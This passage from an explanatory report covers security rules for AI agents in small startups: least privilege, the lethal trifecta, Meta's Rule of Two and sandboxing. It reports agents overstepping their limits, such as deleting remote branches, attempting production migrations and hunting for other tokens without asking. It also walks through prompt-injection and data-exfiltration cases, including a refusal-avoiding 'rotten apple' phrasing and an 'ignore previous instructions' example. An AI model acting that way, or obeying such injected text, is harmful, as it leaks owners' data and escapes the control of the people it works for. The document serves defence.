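# Security rules for AI agents in early-stage startups: access controls and the separation of capabilities

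## Coding and writing agents in a small company, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. It can read files or messages, choose a step, carry it out and use the result to decide what to do next. A coding agent reads and edits a codebase and runs commands. A writing agent drafts or sends text such as support replies, reports and posts. An AI-native startup is a young company that organises its ordinary work around such agents, from programming to answering customers.

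Security rules for agents limit what each agent in a company may read, change and send. Agents need some access to be useful, but much of the text they read comes from people the company has never met, such as customers, strangers filing bug reports and people who write web pages. Many of the rules therefore limit which kinds of access a single agent can combine. A founder may let one agent read strangers' emails and another query the customer database, but not let any one agent do both.

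### Model, tools, loop and session

Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a developer's terminal, is a useful example because its developer, the AI company Anthropic, has documented it closely. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* distinguishes the model, which does the reasoning, from the tools, which act. On its own, a language model only produces text. The program around it, which Anthropic calls the harness, gives the model a list of tools (read a file, run a command, search the web). When the model's output requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Nobody scripts the sequence of tool calls in advance. To fix failing tests, for example, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

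A session is one such conversation, with all the text it has accumulated: the user's requests, the company's standing instructions, the files the agent has opened, and the output of its commands. As this text nears its maximum length, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on can disappear. A founder who types "leave the billing tables alone" in the morning cannot count on that instruction still being there in the afternoon. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the program loads into every session. That helps, but the file is only text for the model to read and does not stop a command from running.

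### Whose access the agent uses

Anthropic says Claude Code can run "any command you could run", and most of the security questions in a small company stem from this ability. A developer's laptop usually holds credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, and an agent on that laptop can generally use them too. An agent that works unattended, for example on a support inbox, has no user present whose access it can use, so someone creates an account or token for it, and the agent can do whatever that account or token permits.

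The possible harm depends on which systems the credentials give access to. Software companies distinguish production, the live systems and data that customers depend on, from staging, a test copy where a broken change does not affect customers. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can quickly undo a bad edit, but the snapshots do not cover databases, deployments or anything else on a remote machine. If the agent empties a table in production, the company needs a backup to restore the data.

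Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access its task needs. A calendar assistant, for example, should see only its own user's meetings. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder for agents by comparing them with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and other people can check the list against the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language to work from. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) saying that the work is done. The narrowest adequate permission covers only that page and its comment box, but nobody can know this until the user has typed the request. If the user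 then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permission changes, and by now the session may contain text that a stranger wrote on the page. A busy company will be tempted to grant one broad permission that covers every request it can imagine.

Connectors widen the access further. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and services. A database provider, for example, can run a server that offers tools. Once a user connects an agent to that server, the model can choose to query the database just as it can choose to read a file. The specification warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution. It requires applications to obtain the user's consent before a tool runs, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. Enforcement is left to the developers of the application and the server, so the safeguards depend on when they add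 them. In the announcement of the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), the head of product at the database company Supabase welcomed a change that lets its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. His team had wanted the feature for a while but could not easily build it before. The maintainers also report close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. Automated builds download such kits repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show how many companies use them, but connectors are clearly no longer unusual.

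### Instructions hidden in documents

Some of what an agent reads is untrusted input, meaning text or images that an outsider could have written or altered. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in this input and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter's software tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, but the candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has followed part of the CV as an instruction when it should have treated the whole CV as data.

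Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack that programmers have learned to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, a careless site passes them along, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that a language model can't be protected in the same way, because it receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line arrive in the same form. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, or by training a model to give its instructions priority over anything in the data, but neither method guarantees that the model will ignore instructions hidden in the data.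 David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, and that companies should concentrate on limiting what a successful attack can do.

Christodorescu and colleagues raise the same worry. If a guard correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can work on the remaining one per cent. They also point out that users often want an agent to obey text it finds along the way. An agent summarising issue 745 may see that the issue depends on another one and sensibly read that as well. A tool's manual is also a set of instructions from outside. A model that ignored every instruction in every document would be immune to injection but of little use. On their account, a helpful adjustment differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and present agents have poor means of establishing where an instruction came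 from.

### Three dangers

Prompt injection lets an outsider steer the agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a case in which an unknown sender's email contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already has legitimate access to the inbox and uses it on the wrong person's behalf. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. David C advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. This danger is behind the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Rule of Two", which both concern the capabilities a single agent may combine.

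An agent can also make a destructive mistake without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, parallel versions of the code, from a remote server. Another attempted migrations, changes to a database's structure, against a production database. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but oversteps, from honest mistakes, where it takes a shared resource for a test one. It lists a model pursuing a goal of its own as a further cause. For someone deciding on access, the causes matter less than the fact that the agent could reach what it broke. The deletion at PocketOS,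 a young software company, was also a destructive mistake made without an attacker.

These examples are believable because Anthropic is admitting faults in a product it sells. Anthropic gives no total for the log, so the examples can't show how often such failures happen. They do show that rules about untrusted input are not enough, because an agent that reads only trusted input can still delete the wrong table.

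Agents can also expose credentials. The same log records an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another that ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching the machine's settings for other tokens it might use. The harm from a leaked key can outlast the session. Anyone with a copy can use it from another computer months later, even if the agent has been shut down, until someone cancels the key. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns about keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect badly. A thief who uses such a key appears in the records as the trusted agent. Saved sessions can also expose keys. Claude Code stores its sessions as plain text on the user's computer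 so that people can resume them, and the file may include a key that appeared in a command's output.

These dangers overlap in practice. An outsider may trick an agent into revealing a key, or an agent may find a key by itself and break something with it. They still call for different precautions: keeping untrusted text away from the agent, blocking its access to production systems, and giving it keys that have limited permissions and are easy to revoke.

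### What is particular to an early-stage firm

Good figures on how far young companies rely on agents are scarce, and the most careful independent count covers public code projects rather than companies. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 public projects created after late August 2025 and found traces of coding agents in 72 to 76 per cent, against 26 to 33 per cent of older projects. Among the newer projects with agent-related files, about two in five had more than a fifth of their commits (saved changes) marked as AI-assisted, roughly double the share among their older counterparts. The sample includes only projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), and a great many of them are tools for AI agents, so a startup with a private codebase and a different kind of product could look different.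 The count may also be too low, because agents do not always leave a trace.

Survey evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. For *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026*, Gergely (2026) surveyed more than 900 subscribers to his newsletter, who presumably follow new tools more closely than most. According to a summary by COR Summit, 75 per cent of respondents at small startups used Claude Code.

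The most vivid accounts come from people with something to sell. *The Claude Code guide for startups* draws on Anthropic's interviews with more than a dozen fast-growing customers. A co-founder of one, Parahelp, describes himself as non-technical and reports shipping changes to the product. At another, the medical-coding company Cainex, the agent reads auditors' corrections straight from the database. Anthropic chose whom to quote, and the guide gives no method for its headline figure of "100% of bug triage automated". Creator Economy's *Your New Job Is to Onboard AI Agents* has similar stories from interviews. At Linear, which makes project-tracking software, agents summarise every customer conversation and now create most of the tickets. At Factory, a 55-person firm that sells coding agents, staff review only the code changes that agents flag as high-risk. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer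 reported that the software company Craft had told all its staff, engineers or not, to try an in-house agent in their work. These accounts show that some companies work this way, but those companies have customers and money. A firm of six may have neither the testing nor the spare staff that make these practices tolerable.

In a company of six, the founders opened every account themselves and hold administrator rights to all of them, so an agent on a founder's laptop may start with access to the whole company's systems. Production and staging often share one cloud account, so a token meant for staging may also work in production. People create broad tokens because a narrow one takes another ten minutes to set up, and ten more when the agent needs something new. There is no security team to restrict them later. This description is based on common practice, not a measured finding, but larger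 organisations can make the same mistakes. In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and evaluates the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who gets into a minor tool connected to the agent then gains all of the agent's access.

Such firms accept this because they need to move fast. A startup has limited money and larger competitors, and one founder in Anthropic's guide describes rivals with ten times the headcount. Founders immediately notice when a security rule slows every release, while the breach it prevents may never happen. The Australian guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An AI-native startup can hardly follow that advice and remain AI-native, but it can still decide which access each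 agent gets.

### Six people and three agents

A hypothetical six-person company sells invoicing software to small businesses. Its production database holds customers' names, bank details and unpaid invoices, and the staging copy is in the same cloud account. The company uses three agents.

The coding agent runs on the founders' and engineers' laptops and can run any command they can, including the one that puts a new version into production. A second agent reads, labels and comments on the bug reports that anyone can file on the company's public GitHub page. It uses a token that a founder created from his own account in the first week, and that token also gives access to the company's private code. The writing agent reads the support inbox, looks up each sender's invoices in the production database and sends a reply.

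Each of these arrangements saved someone time, but together they expose the company to all three dangers. A stranger can get text to the bug-sorting agent by filing a report and to the writing agent by sending an email. Although the coding agent does not read the public page by itself, an engineer who tells it to fix a reported bug gives it a stranger's text on a laptop that can reach production.

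## The rule against combining sensitive data with untrusted input

All three agents at the invoicing company read strangers' text, have access to something private, and can send information out. A separation rule forbids any single agent from holding a specified combination of capabilities like these. The three capabilities are untrusted input (U), sensitive access (S) and an outbound channel (E), which is any way for information to leave the company, such as a web request, an email or a public comment. People who write separation rules agree that U, S and E together are dangerous, but disagree about how much more to forbid.

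### From the lethal trifecta to the pair ban

Willison (2025) named the full combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warned people who connect tools to a model themselves against combining private data, content that an attacker could control, and a means of external communication that could be used to send the data out. One of his examples is GitHub's official connector, which provides all three by itself. Anyone can file an issue on a public project, and the agent can read its user's private projects and open a pull request (a proposed code change) that the public can see.

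Researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed how an attack on this connector would work. They filed a public issue complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking for a list of everything else he was working on. The user only asked the agent to look at the issues. According to Willison's *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), the agent then opened a public pull request describing the user's private projects, one of which held his plans to move to South America.

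Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Changing state means making a lasting change, such as editing a database record or deleting a file. An agent that needs all three may still run under supervision, meaning a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

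Meta's third property is wider than Willison's. Suppose an agent reads strangers' emails and customer records, and can delete those records but cannot send anything out. It falls outside the lethal trifecta because it cannot leak data, but it needs supervision under the Rule of Two. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change because injected instructions can do other harm besides data theft, and his own formula covers only theft. Meta's second property is also wider, since it includes important systems even if they hold no secrets, such as the one that deploys code to production.

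Meta modelled its rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows a piece of code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. If a program is written in an unsafe language such as C++, a malformed file can corrupt its memory and give an attacker control. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code with all three properties, so a programmer who must process files from the internet either uses a safer language or runs the code in a sandbox with few privileges.

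Applied literally to agents, Chromium's rule is stricter than Meta's. A programmer can replace C++ with a safer language, but no model yet reliably separates instructions from data. The unsafe component is therefore always present, so the designer must choose between untrusted input and high privilege. This leads to the pair ban, which forbids an agent from holding both U and S, even if it has no outbound channel.

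### Counting the combinations

An agent either has or lacks each of U, S and E, which gives eight possible combinations. Banning all three together leaves seven. Banning U and S together, with or without E, leaves six, so by this count the pair ban is only slightly stricter.

The count leaves out the ability to change state, which Meta's rule also covers. Adding it as a fourth capability, W, gives sixteen combinations, and the rules differ only on the four that contain both U and S. The lethal trifecta prohibits two of these, the Rule of Two prohibits three unless someone supervises the agent, and the pair ban prohibits all four.

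| What an agent with U and S can also do | May it run under the lethal trifecta? | Under the Rule of Two? | Under the pair ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more: it only shows its answer to an employee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change state (W) | Yes | Only with supervision | No |
| Send information out (E) | No | Only with supervision | No |
| Both (W and E) | No | Only with supervision | No |

The first row covers, for example, an assistant that reads a complaint alongside the customer's account and writes a summary for an employee. Meta accepts this. One reason to forbid it is that hidden instructions in the complaint could still distort the summary and mislead the employee, a lesser harm that Meta says its rule does not address. A stronger reason is that the company may be wrong to believe that the agent cannot send information out.

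The rules also differ on how an agent's permissions may change during a session. Meta lets an agent browse the internet without access to internal systems, then gain that access once its outbound channel is permanently closed. The untrusted web text is still in the session at that point, so a company that bans combining sensitive data with untrusted input would have to start a new session first.

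### Why remove a capability instead of filtering attacks

The argument for all three rules starts from David C's warning that companies may never be able to rule out prompt injection. Anyone who gives an agent untrusted input must therefore assume that it may at some point act for an outsider. Microsoft's *Information flow control* notes that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it could do for its user.

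To steal customer records, an attacker needs to get text to the agent, the agent has to read the records, and the records have to reach a place the attacker can see. Blocking any one of these steps stops the theft. A founder can do this with ordinary software, by issuing a narrower token or cutting a network connection, and the block holds whatever the model outputs. This is why Meta describes the reduction in severity as deterministic.

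An alternative to restricting the agent's capabilities is to filter its input, usually with another model that scans incoming text for attacks. Willison says that vendors of such filters often claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks and that some filters might reach 99 per cent, but he considers both rates too low. He argues that if defences against SQL injection had worked only 99 per cent of the time, thieves would have emptied our bank accounts decades ago. Andrew Bullen, head of AI security at the payments company Stripe, also thinks a one per cent success rate for attacks is too high, according to *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, a summary of a March 2026 talk.

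These percentages matter because the attacker decides how often to try. If a filter misses one attack in a hundred and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 50 per cent after 69 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. Sending 300 emails to a support inbox costs almost nothing. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes the odds worse for the company. An alert defender might notice the pattern and block the sender, but a company of six may well have nobody watching for it.

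People disagree about whether models have since become reliable enough to relax the rules. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026) includes Anthropic's claim from that summer that it had stopped nearly every attack on Claude Code's auto mode, in which software judges the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Willison wanted independent confirmation and later described an attack that researcher Johann Rehberger says usually defeats the same protection (Willison, 2026).

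Willison thinks that if a company has to remove one of the three capabilities, E is usually the easiest, because the company can limit where an agent sends information. Many agents exist to work with private data, and outside text arrives by so many routes that it is hard to keep out. According to *Lethal Trifecta*, Bullen goes further and argues that outbound traffic is the only one of the three that a real company can feasibly remove.

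OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. The mode restricts outbound network requests but does not stop injected text from distorting an answer. OpenAI's security chief says the mode isn't meant for everyone, because users lose some functions. An agent that answers customers loses much of its usefulness without E, because its job is to send replies.

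### The invoicing company under each rule

The founders set up all three agents at the invoicing company in ways that break every version of the rule. The coding agent breaks it when an engineer gives it a bug report from a stranger. The table shows a modest change to each agent that would make it comply.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Pair ban | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
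| Bug-sorting agent | Passes with a token that covers only the public bug page | Passes with the same token | Passes with the same token | It cannot match a report to the private code that caused the bug |
| Writing agent | Passes if it only drafts replies and an employee sends them | Passes if its database access is also read-only | Must be split: one part reads emails, another looks up invoices without seeing the emails | Instant replies; under the pair ban, answers to unusual billing questions |
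| Coding agent | Passes if sessions that read outside text cannot send anything out of the company | Passes if those sessions also cannot change production, and an engineer approves each code change | Must be split: sessions with sensitive access never read outside text | Web search during many tasks; under the pair ban, an engineer must also restate each bug report |

The bug-sorting agent is easy to fix because it never needed the private code. A narrower token satisfies all three rules and costs little.

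Splitting the writing agent takes more work. The half that reads the email would have no database access and could pass on only a category from a fixed list and an invoice number. Ordinary code would check that the invoice belongs to the sender's account, look up its status, and fill in a standard reply to the address on file. Chromium's programmers use a similar method for risky image files. A sandboxed process converts the image into a plain grid of pixels before a more privileged process touches it, and the programmers still treat the resulting values as untrusted. The invoicing company needs to do the same, because a stranger could write in with another customer's invoice number. An employee would have to answer emails that don't fit any category, such as one from a customer who thinks a change of plan led to a double charge.

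The coding agent loses the most capability under this rule. In *Escaping the Trifecta*, Duffield (2026) considers an agent that receives each new bug ticket and proposes a fix. It struggles with production problems if it cannot see production data, and with problems in other companies' systems if it cannot search the web. A web search both brings in untrusted text (U) and sends the query out (E).

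How much the pair ban restricts an agent depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. Meta's diagram of its rule lists source code as sensitive data. Under that definition, an agent working on a startup's private code could not read any web pages. A founder might instead decide that code without keys in it is not sensitive, and apply S only to customer records, credentials and production systems. The ban would then restrict agents much less, but an attacker could steal the code.

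The security company Sophos acknowledges in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the rule makes agents less useful. It says some valuable agents can work within the limits, but the people deploying agents usually want one that reads their data, understands outside material and takes action. The data company Databricks proposes in *Innocent until combined* to limit this loss by tracking what an agent has actually read. In its demonstration, an agent reads untrusted content and a confidential revenue figure, and a policy outside the model then blocks the agent's outgoing email. When the same agent handles a request for a password-reset link, it reads no private data and can reply as usual. At the invoicing company, this would let the writing agent answer general questions at once and hold back only the replies that draw on an invoice. Databricks says the policy produces no false positives in normal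 work, but it sells the product, and staged examples cannot show how well the policy would work on a real inbox.

### Private data that strangers wrote

Much of the text in a private database comes from strangers, but all these rules assume that a company can tell its private data from strangers' text. The invoicing company's customers, for example, type their company names, support messages and invoice notes. An agent that reads only the production database may therefore hold U as well as S.

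General Analysis, a security firm, used Supabase's database connector to demonstrate the problem. In its scenario, a developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent follows the instructions, and the attacker reads the tokens in the ticket. The agent got the malicious text from the company's own database and leaked the tokens through an ordinary database write.

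Zenity Labs found that a stranger's email can reach a developer's coding agent as an internal ticket, because some companies automatically turn support emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. Zenity's message asked the agent to find a "rotten apple", which it described as a long string beginning with "eyJ", as many login tokens do. Models often refuse a plain request to steal keys, but the odd description made a refusal less likely.

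Security engineers address this problem by tracking where data came from, a method known as taint tracking or information-flow control. In Microsoft's version, every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent produces gets the most cautious combination of its sources' labels. If the writing agent combines a stranger's email with a confidential invoice, its draft is both untrusted and confidential, so a program outside the model can refuse to send it without approval.

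A note that a customer typed on an invoice is labelled both untrusted and confidential, so an agent that reads only that field already breaks the pair ban. A company can avoid this by giving the agent a database view that excludes free text, because amounts, dates and payment statuses leave very little room for an instruction. But the agent then can't read a note explaining why a customer is withholding payment, which is sometimes what an employee needs to know.

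Someone still has to assign the first labels, and it is easy to label too much as trusted. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes an agent that helps staff respond to security incidents. It reads production logs and uses the workplace chat program Slack. Anthropic counted its untrusted content as "none" because both sources lie inside the company's trust boundary. That may be right for Anthropic's logs, but many companies' logs record text that visitors send, such as the web addresses they request. A startup copying this design should check its own logs before trusting them.

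### Harm without stolen secrets

An agent can do damage without revealing any secrets. Meta's original diagram marked the overlap between any two of its properties as "safe". Willison objected that untrusted input plus the power to change state could cause harm even without access to private data. In response, Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, also clarified that sensitive access includes access to any system that matters. He said an agent without it can therefore change state only where doing so can't cause a serious security problem, such as in a sandbox cut off from production. This answers most of Willison's objection, because an agent that can wipe the production database has sensitive access even if it can't read any of the data.

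After the founders narrow its token, the bug-sorting agent can still do harm because it can read strangers' reports and post public comments. A stranger might trick it into closing every open report, or into posting a fraudulent payment link under the company's name. Customers could lose money even if nobody stole any data. The founders could prevent this by allowing the agent only to add labels from a fixed list. Willison (2026) notes in *Clinejection* that a real attack of this kind, the compromise of the coding tool Cline, began with the title of a public issue.

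Bullen has proposed a simpler test based on a "lethal bifecta", which *Lethal Bifecta* describes as untrusted content combined with the ability to take a sensitive action. On Ayzenberg's reading, most agents that fail this test also have all three of Meta's properties, since a sensitive action changes the state of an important system or sends something from it. Bullen's test therefore catches few agents that Meta's rule would miss, but founders may find it easier to apply.

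### Agents that share notes

Two agents that each obey the rule can still break it together. Suppose the bug-sorting agent has U and E, while the coding agent has S and E and never reads outside text directly. The bug-sorting agent writes summaries in a shared task list, which the coding agent reads every morning. A stranger's hidden instruction may survive in a summary, reach the coding agent and make it leak a key.

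*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a formal way to find such combinations. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as two-way even when one agent only assigns work to the other, because the returned results can also carry injected text. An agent's effective autonomy includes the actions of every agent it can reach through a chain of influence.

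Parisel counts a connection only if its possible impact reaches a threshold the company chooses. To measure impact, he arranges the company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the root and departments below it. The distance between two separate resources is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Before adjusting for sensitivity, the distance is 1/2 if the resources share only the root (D = 0) and 1/8 if they belong to the same department (D = 1). When two agents share a resource, the impact is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read.

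A company of six does not need the distances. It can list what each agent reads and writes, draw an arrow wherever one agent's output can reach another, and apply the separation rule to the connected agents as a group. Parisel says an arrow shows only that influence is possible under the current permissions. His method will therefore flag many harmless arrangements, and may flag all of them in a company where every agent uses the same workspace.

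An attacker can steal data only if injected instructions reach an agent with secrets and the secrets then reach an outbound channel. If the coding agent had no outbound channel and the bug-sorting agent could not read anything the coding agent wrote, a hidden instruction might reach the secrets, but the secrets could not get out. The rule against combining sensitive data with untrusted input would still forbid this arrangement, because untrusted text would reach an agent with sensitive access.

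Companies can also check what passes between agents. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* advises validating the messages an agent receives from other agents and the output it writes to memory stores. Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*, the documentation for open-source software that runs agents through stages of work, describes how the software applies the same capability check when work passes between stages. The software also treats any tool without a description as having U, S and E. This default is sensible for a small company, where someone in a rush will eventually connect a tool without describing it.

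Saved memory creates the same problem for a single agent. Meta's rule applies within a session, and a new session with an empty context counts as a fresh start. But if the agent saves notes and loads them the next day, they can bring untrusted text into the new session. A commentary on Meta's post with the same title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether changing state includes changing the agent's own internal state. *The Rule of Two*, from Pitboss, another open-source tool, offers a workable answer by counting changes to anything outside the conversation, including files. On that reading, saving a memory file changes state, and any untrusted text in it should still count as untrusted when the agent reads it again.

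### Outbound channels that are easy to miss

A company that relies on removing E has to find every outbound channel, and Willison's collection shows that experienced developers often miss one. In the classic case, an injected instruction makes the agent display an image from the attacker's website in a chat window, with private data in the image's address. When the chat window loads the image, the attacker's server records the address, including the data.

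Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker even though the email itself went only to the user.

Allowlists, which permit connections only to named destinations, can fail too. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed its agent to contact a short list of websites, including Anthropic's own service. The security firm PromptArmor hid instructions that made the agent upload the user's files to Anthropic's service with the attacker's account key, so the attacker could collect them later. The business-software company Salesforce allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and showed that it would receive customer data.

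Ayush Paul found a subtler gap in the Claude chat app. Its web tool blocked addresses that the model had made up, so the model couldn't put private data into an address. But the tool would follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and included instructions for the model to find the user's profile by following the letters of the user's name. The sequence of visits spelled out the name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

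Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, and Willison says vendors fixed nearly all the earlier ones promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. The cases therefore don't show how often criminals succeed, but they do show that a founder should start by blocking all outbound traffic and then permit a few destinations. A sandbox or network limit should enforce the list. Before adding a destination, the founder should ask whether an outsider could read what the agent sends there. A public code-hosting site or file-sharing service usually fails this test because an attacker can open an account on it.

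The risk of overlooking an outbound channel is also the best argument for the rule against combining sensitive data with untrusted input. An agent without access to sensitive data has little to leak, however many channels the founders missed. But founders can also fail to notice untrusted text coming in, as the Supabase and Jira cases show. For a small company, the rule works best where sensitive data is easy to withhold, such as production keys that a bug-fixing session doesn't need. Blocking outbound channels suits an agent that must read a stranger's message alongside a customer's record.

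In his recent writing about coding agents, Willison has put more weight on removing sensitive access. In November 2025 he recommended that these agents only see keys for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. In August 2026, despite Anthropic's favourable test results, he said he wanted to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Mistakes without an attacker

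None of these rules prevents an agent's own mistakes. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems and rarely waits for a person's approval. It passes Meta's rule because it reads only trusted sources, and it would pass the lethal trifecta and the pair ban for the same reason. It could still run a database change against production by mistake, as an agent in Anthropic's internal log tried to do.

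Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. Some ways of satisfying a separation rule reduce the danger from both attacks and mistakes. Read-only access prevents the writing agent from deleting invoices, whether a stranger tricks it or it misunderstands an employee. Keeping strangers' text away from the coding agent does not prevent mistakes, because the agent can still misread the engineer's request. Even if the invoicing company follows the pair ban perfectly, its coding agent should have a token that works only in staging, and the founders should keep a backup that the agent cannot delete.

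## What young companies say they do

Some young companies have published their rules for the agents they use or sell. For coding agents, most of these rules keep credentials away from the agent, limit its network connections or stop it from writing to production systems. Explicit rules against combining text from strangers with private data are rarer. The clearest ones come from companies whose agents answer customers or decide on access requests.

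### Browser Use: an agent without keys

Browser Use sells agents that operate a web browser, and it says it runs millions of them. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes how the company changed its design as the agents gained abilities. The first agents could only browse, and each ran in isolation with no access to secrets. Browser Use then let agents write Python and run shell commands. Such code can read anything on the machine where it runs, including database passwords and keys for other services. The company therefore moved code execution into a sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent called as a tool. The loop that ran the agent stayed on the company's main server.

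Cundric thinks security was fine at this point. But the agents shared a server with the service customers connected to, so every new release stopped all the agents, and an agent that used too much memory slowed the service down. Browser Use solved this by moving the entire agent into a sandbox.

Each agent now has its own small virtual machine, which starts in under a second. The machine receives three values from outside: a session token, a session number, and the address of a service called the control plane, which holds every real credential. When the machine sends a request, the control plane checks that the token belongs to an active session and then performs the operation with the company's keys.

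When an agent has read a web page, for example, and needs the model to choose its next step, the program in the sandbox sends the new messages and its token to the control plane. The control plane fetches the rest of the conversation from a database, adds the new messages and forwards everything to the model provider using the real key. It then returns the reply, tracks the cost and enforces a spending cap. Since the sandbox doesn't hold the only copy of the conversation, Browser Use can destroy the machine and continue on another.

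File uploads work differently. When the agent saves a spreadsheet in its workspace folder, a background program notices the change and sends the file's path to the control plane. The control plane uses its Amazon credentials to create a presigned URL, a web address that allows uploads to a specific location. The sandbox then uploads the spreadsheet directly to that address. The agent never handles an Amazon key, and the permission covers only the agent's own session.

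An attacker who takes over the agent therefore finds no company keys to steal. The attacker can still use the agent to send the control plane any request its session permits, such as model calls up to the spending cap. The control plane also becomes a more valuable target, because a mistake there could expose every credential.

Cundric acknowledges two drawbacks. Each operation takes an extra network hop, and the company has to deploy three services instead of one. He says the delay is trivial next to the time a model takes to respond. He also says operations teams already know how to handle this kind of complexity, but a company of six may not have an operations team.

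Browser Use also hardens the sandbox before the agent starts. It compiles its Python code to bytecode and deletes the readable source, switches from the administrator account to a restricted one, and removes the three values from the environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts). The restricted account is ordinary least privilege. Deleting the source does nothing to protect customers' data, and decompilers can recover much of the program from its bytecode anyway. Clearing the environment variables stops an agent from printing the token by listing its settings, but the program keeps a copy in memory because it needs the token for every call. Cundric replies that the token is useless outside the sandbox's private network. That would stop a thief who copied the token elsewhere, but not an attacker who is steering the agent from inside the network.

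About six months later, Browser Use moved its sandboxes to an Amazon service for running agents. Cundric writes in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that the division between sandbox and control plane stayed the same. Each request now carries the session token and number, so they are no longer stored in the machine's environment. The machine's Amazon permissions only let it fetch its software and write logs. Each session gets a one-gigabyte folder that is kept during pauses because some of its contents are slow to rebuild. Other sessions can't read the folder, but text from a malicious page could stay there and reach the same agent when it resumes.

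Cundric writes that the sandbox has no direct access to the outside world, but his network rules allow connections to public HTTPS addresses, which covers nearly every website. The agent uses these connections to control a remote browser and move files. The design protects Browser Use's keys well but does much less to protect private data that a customer gives the agent during a task. If an agent reads a customer's account and then a hostile web page, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, even though it holds no company key.

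### Keys that leaked anyway

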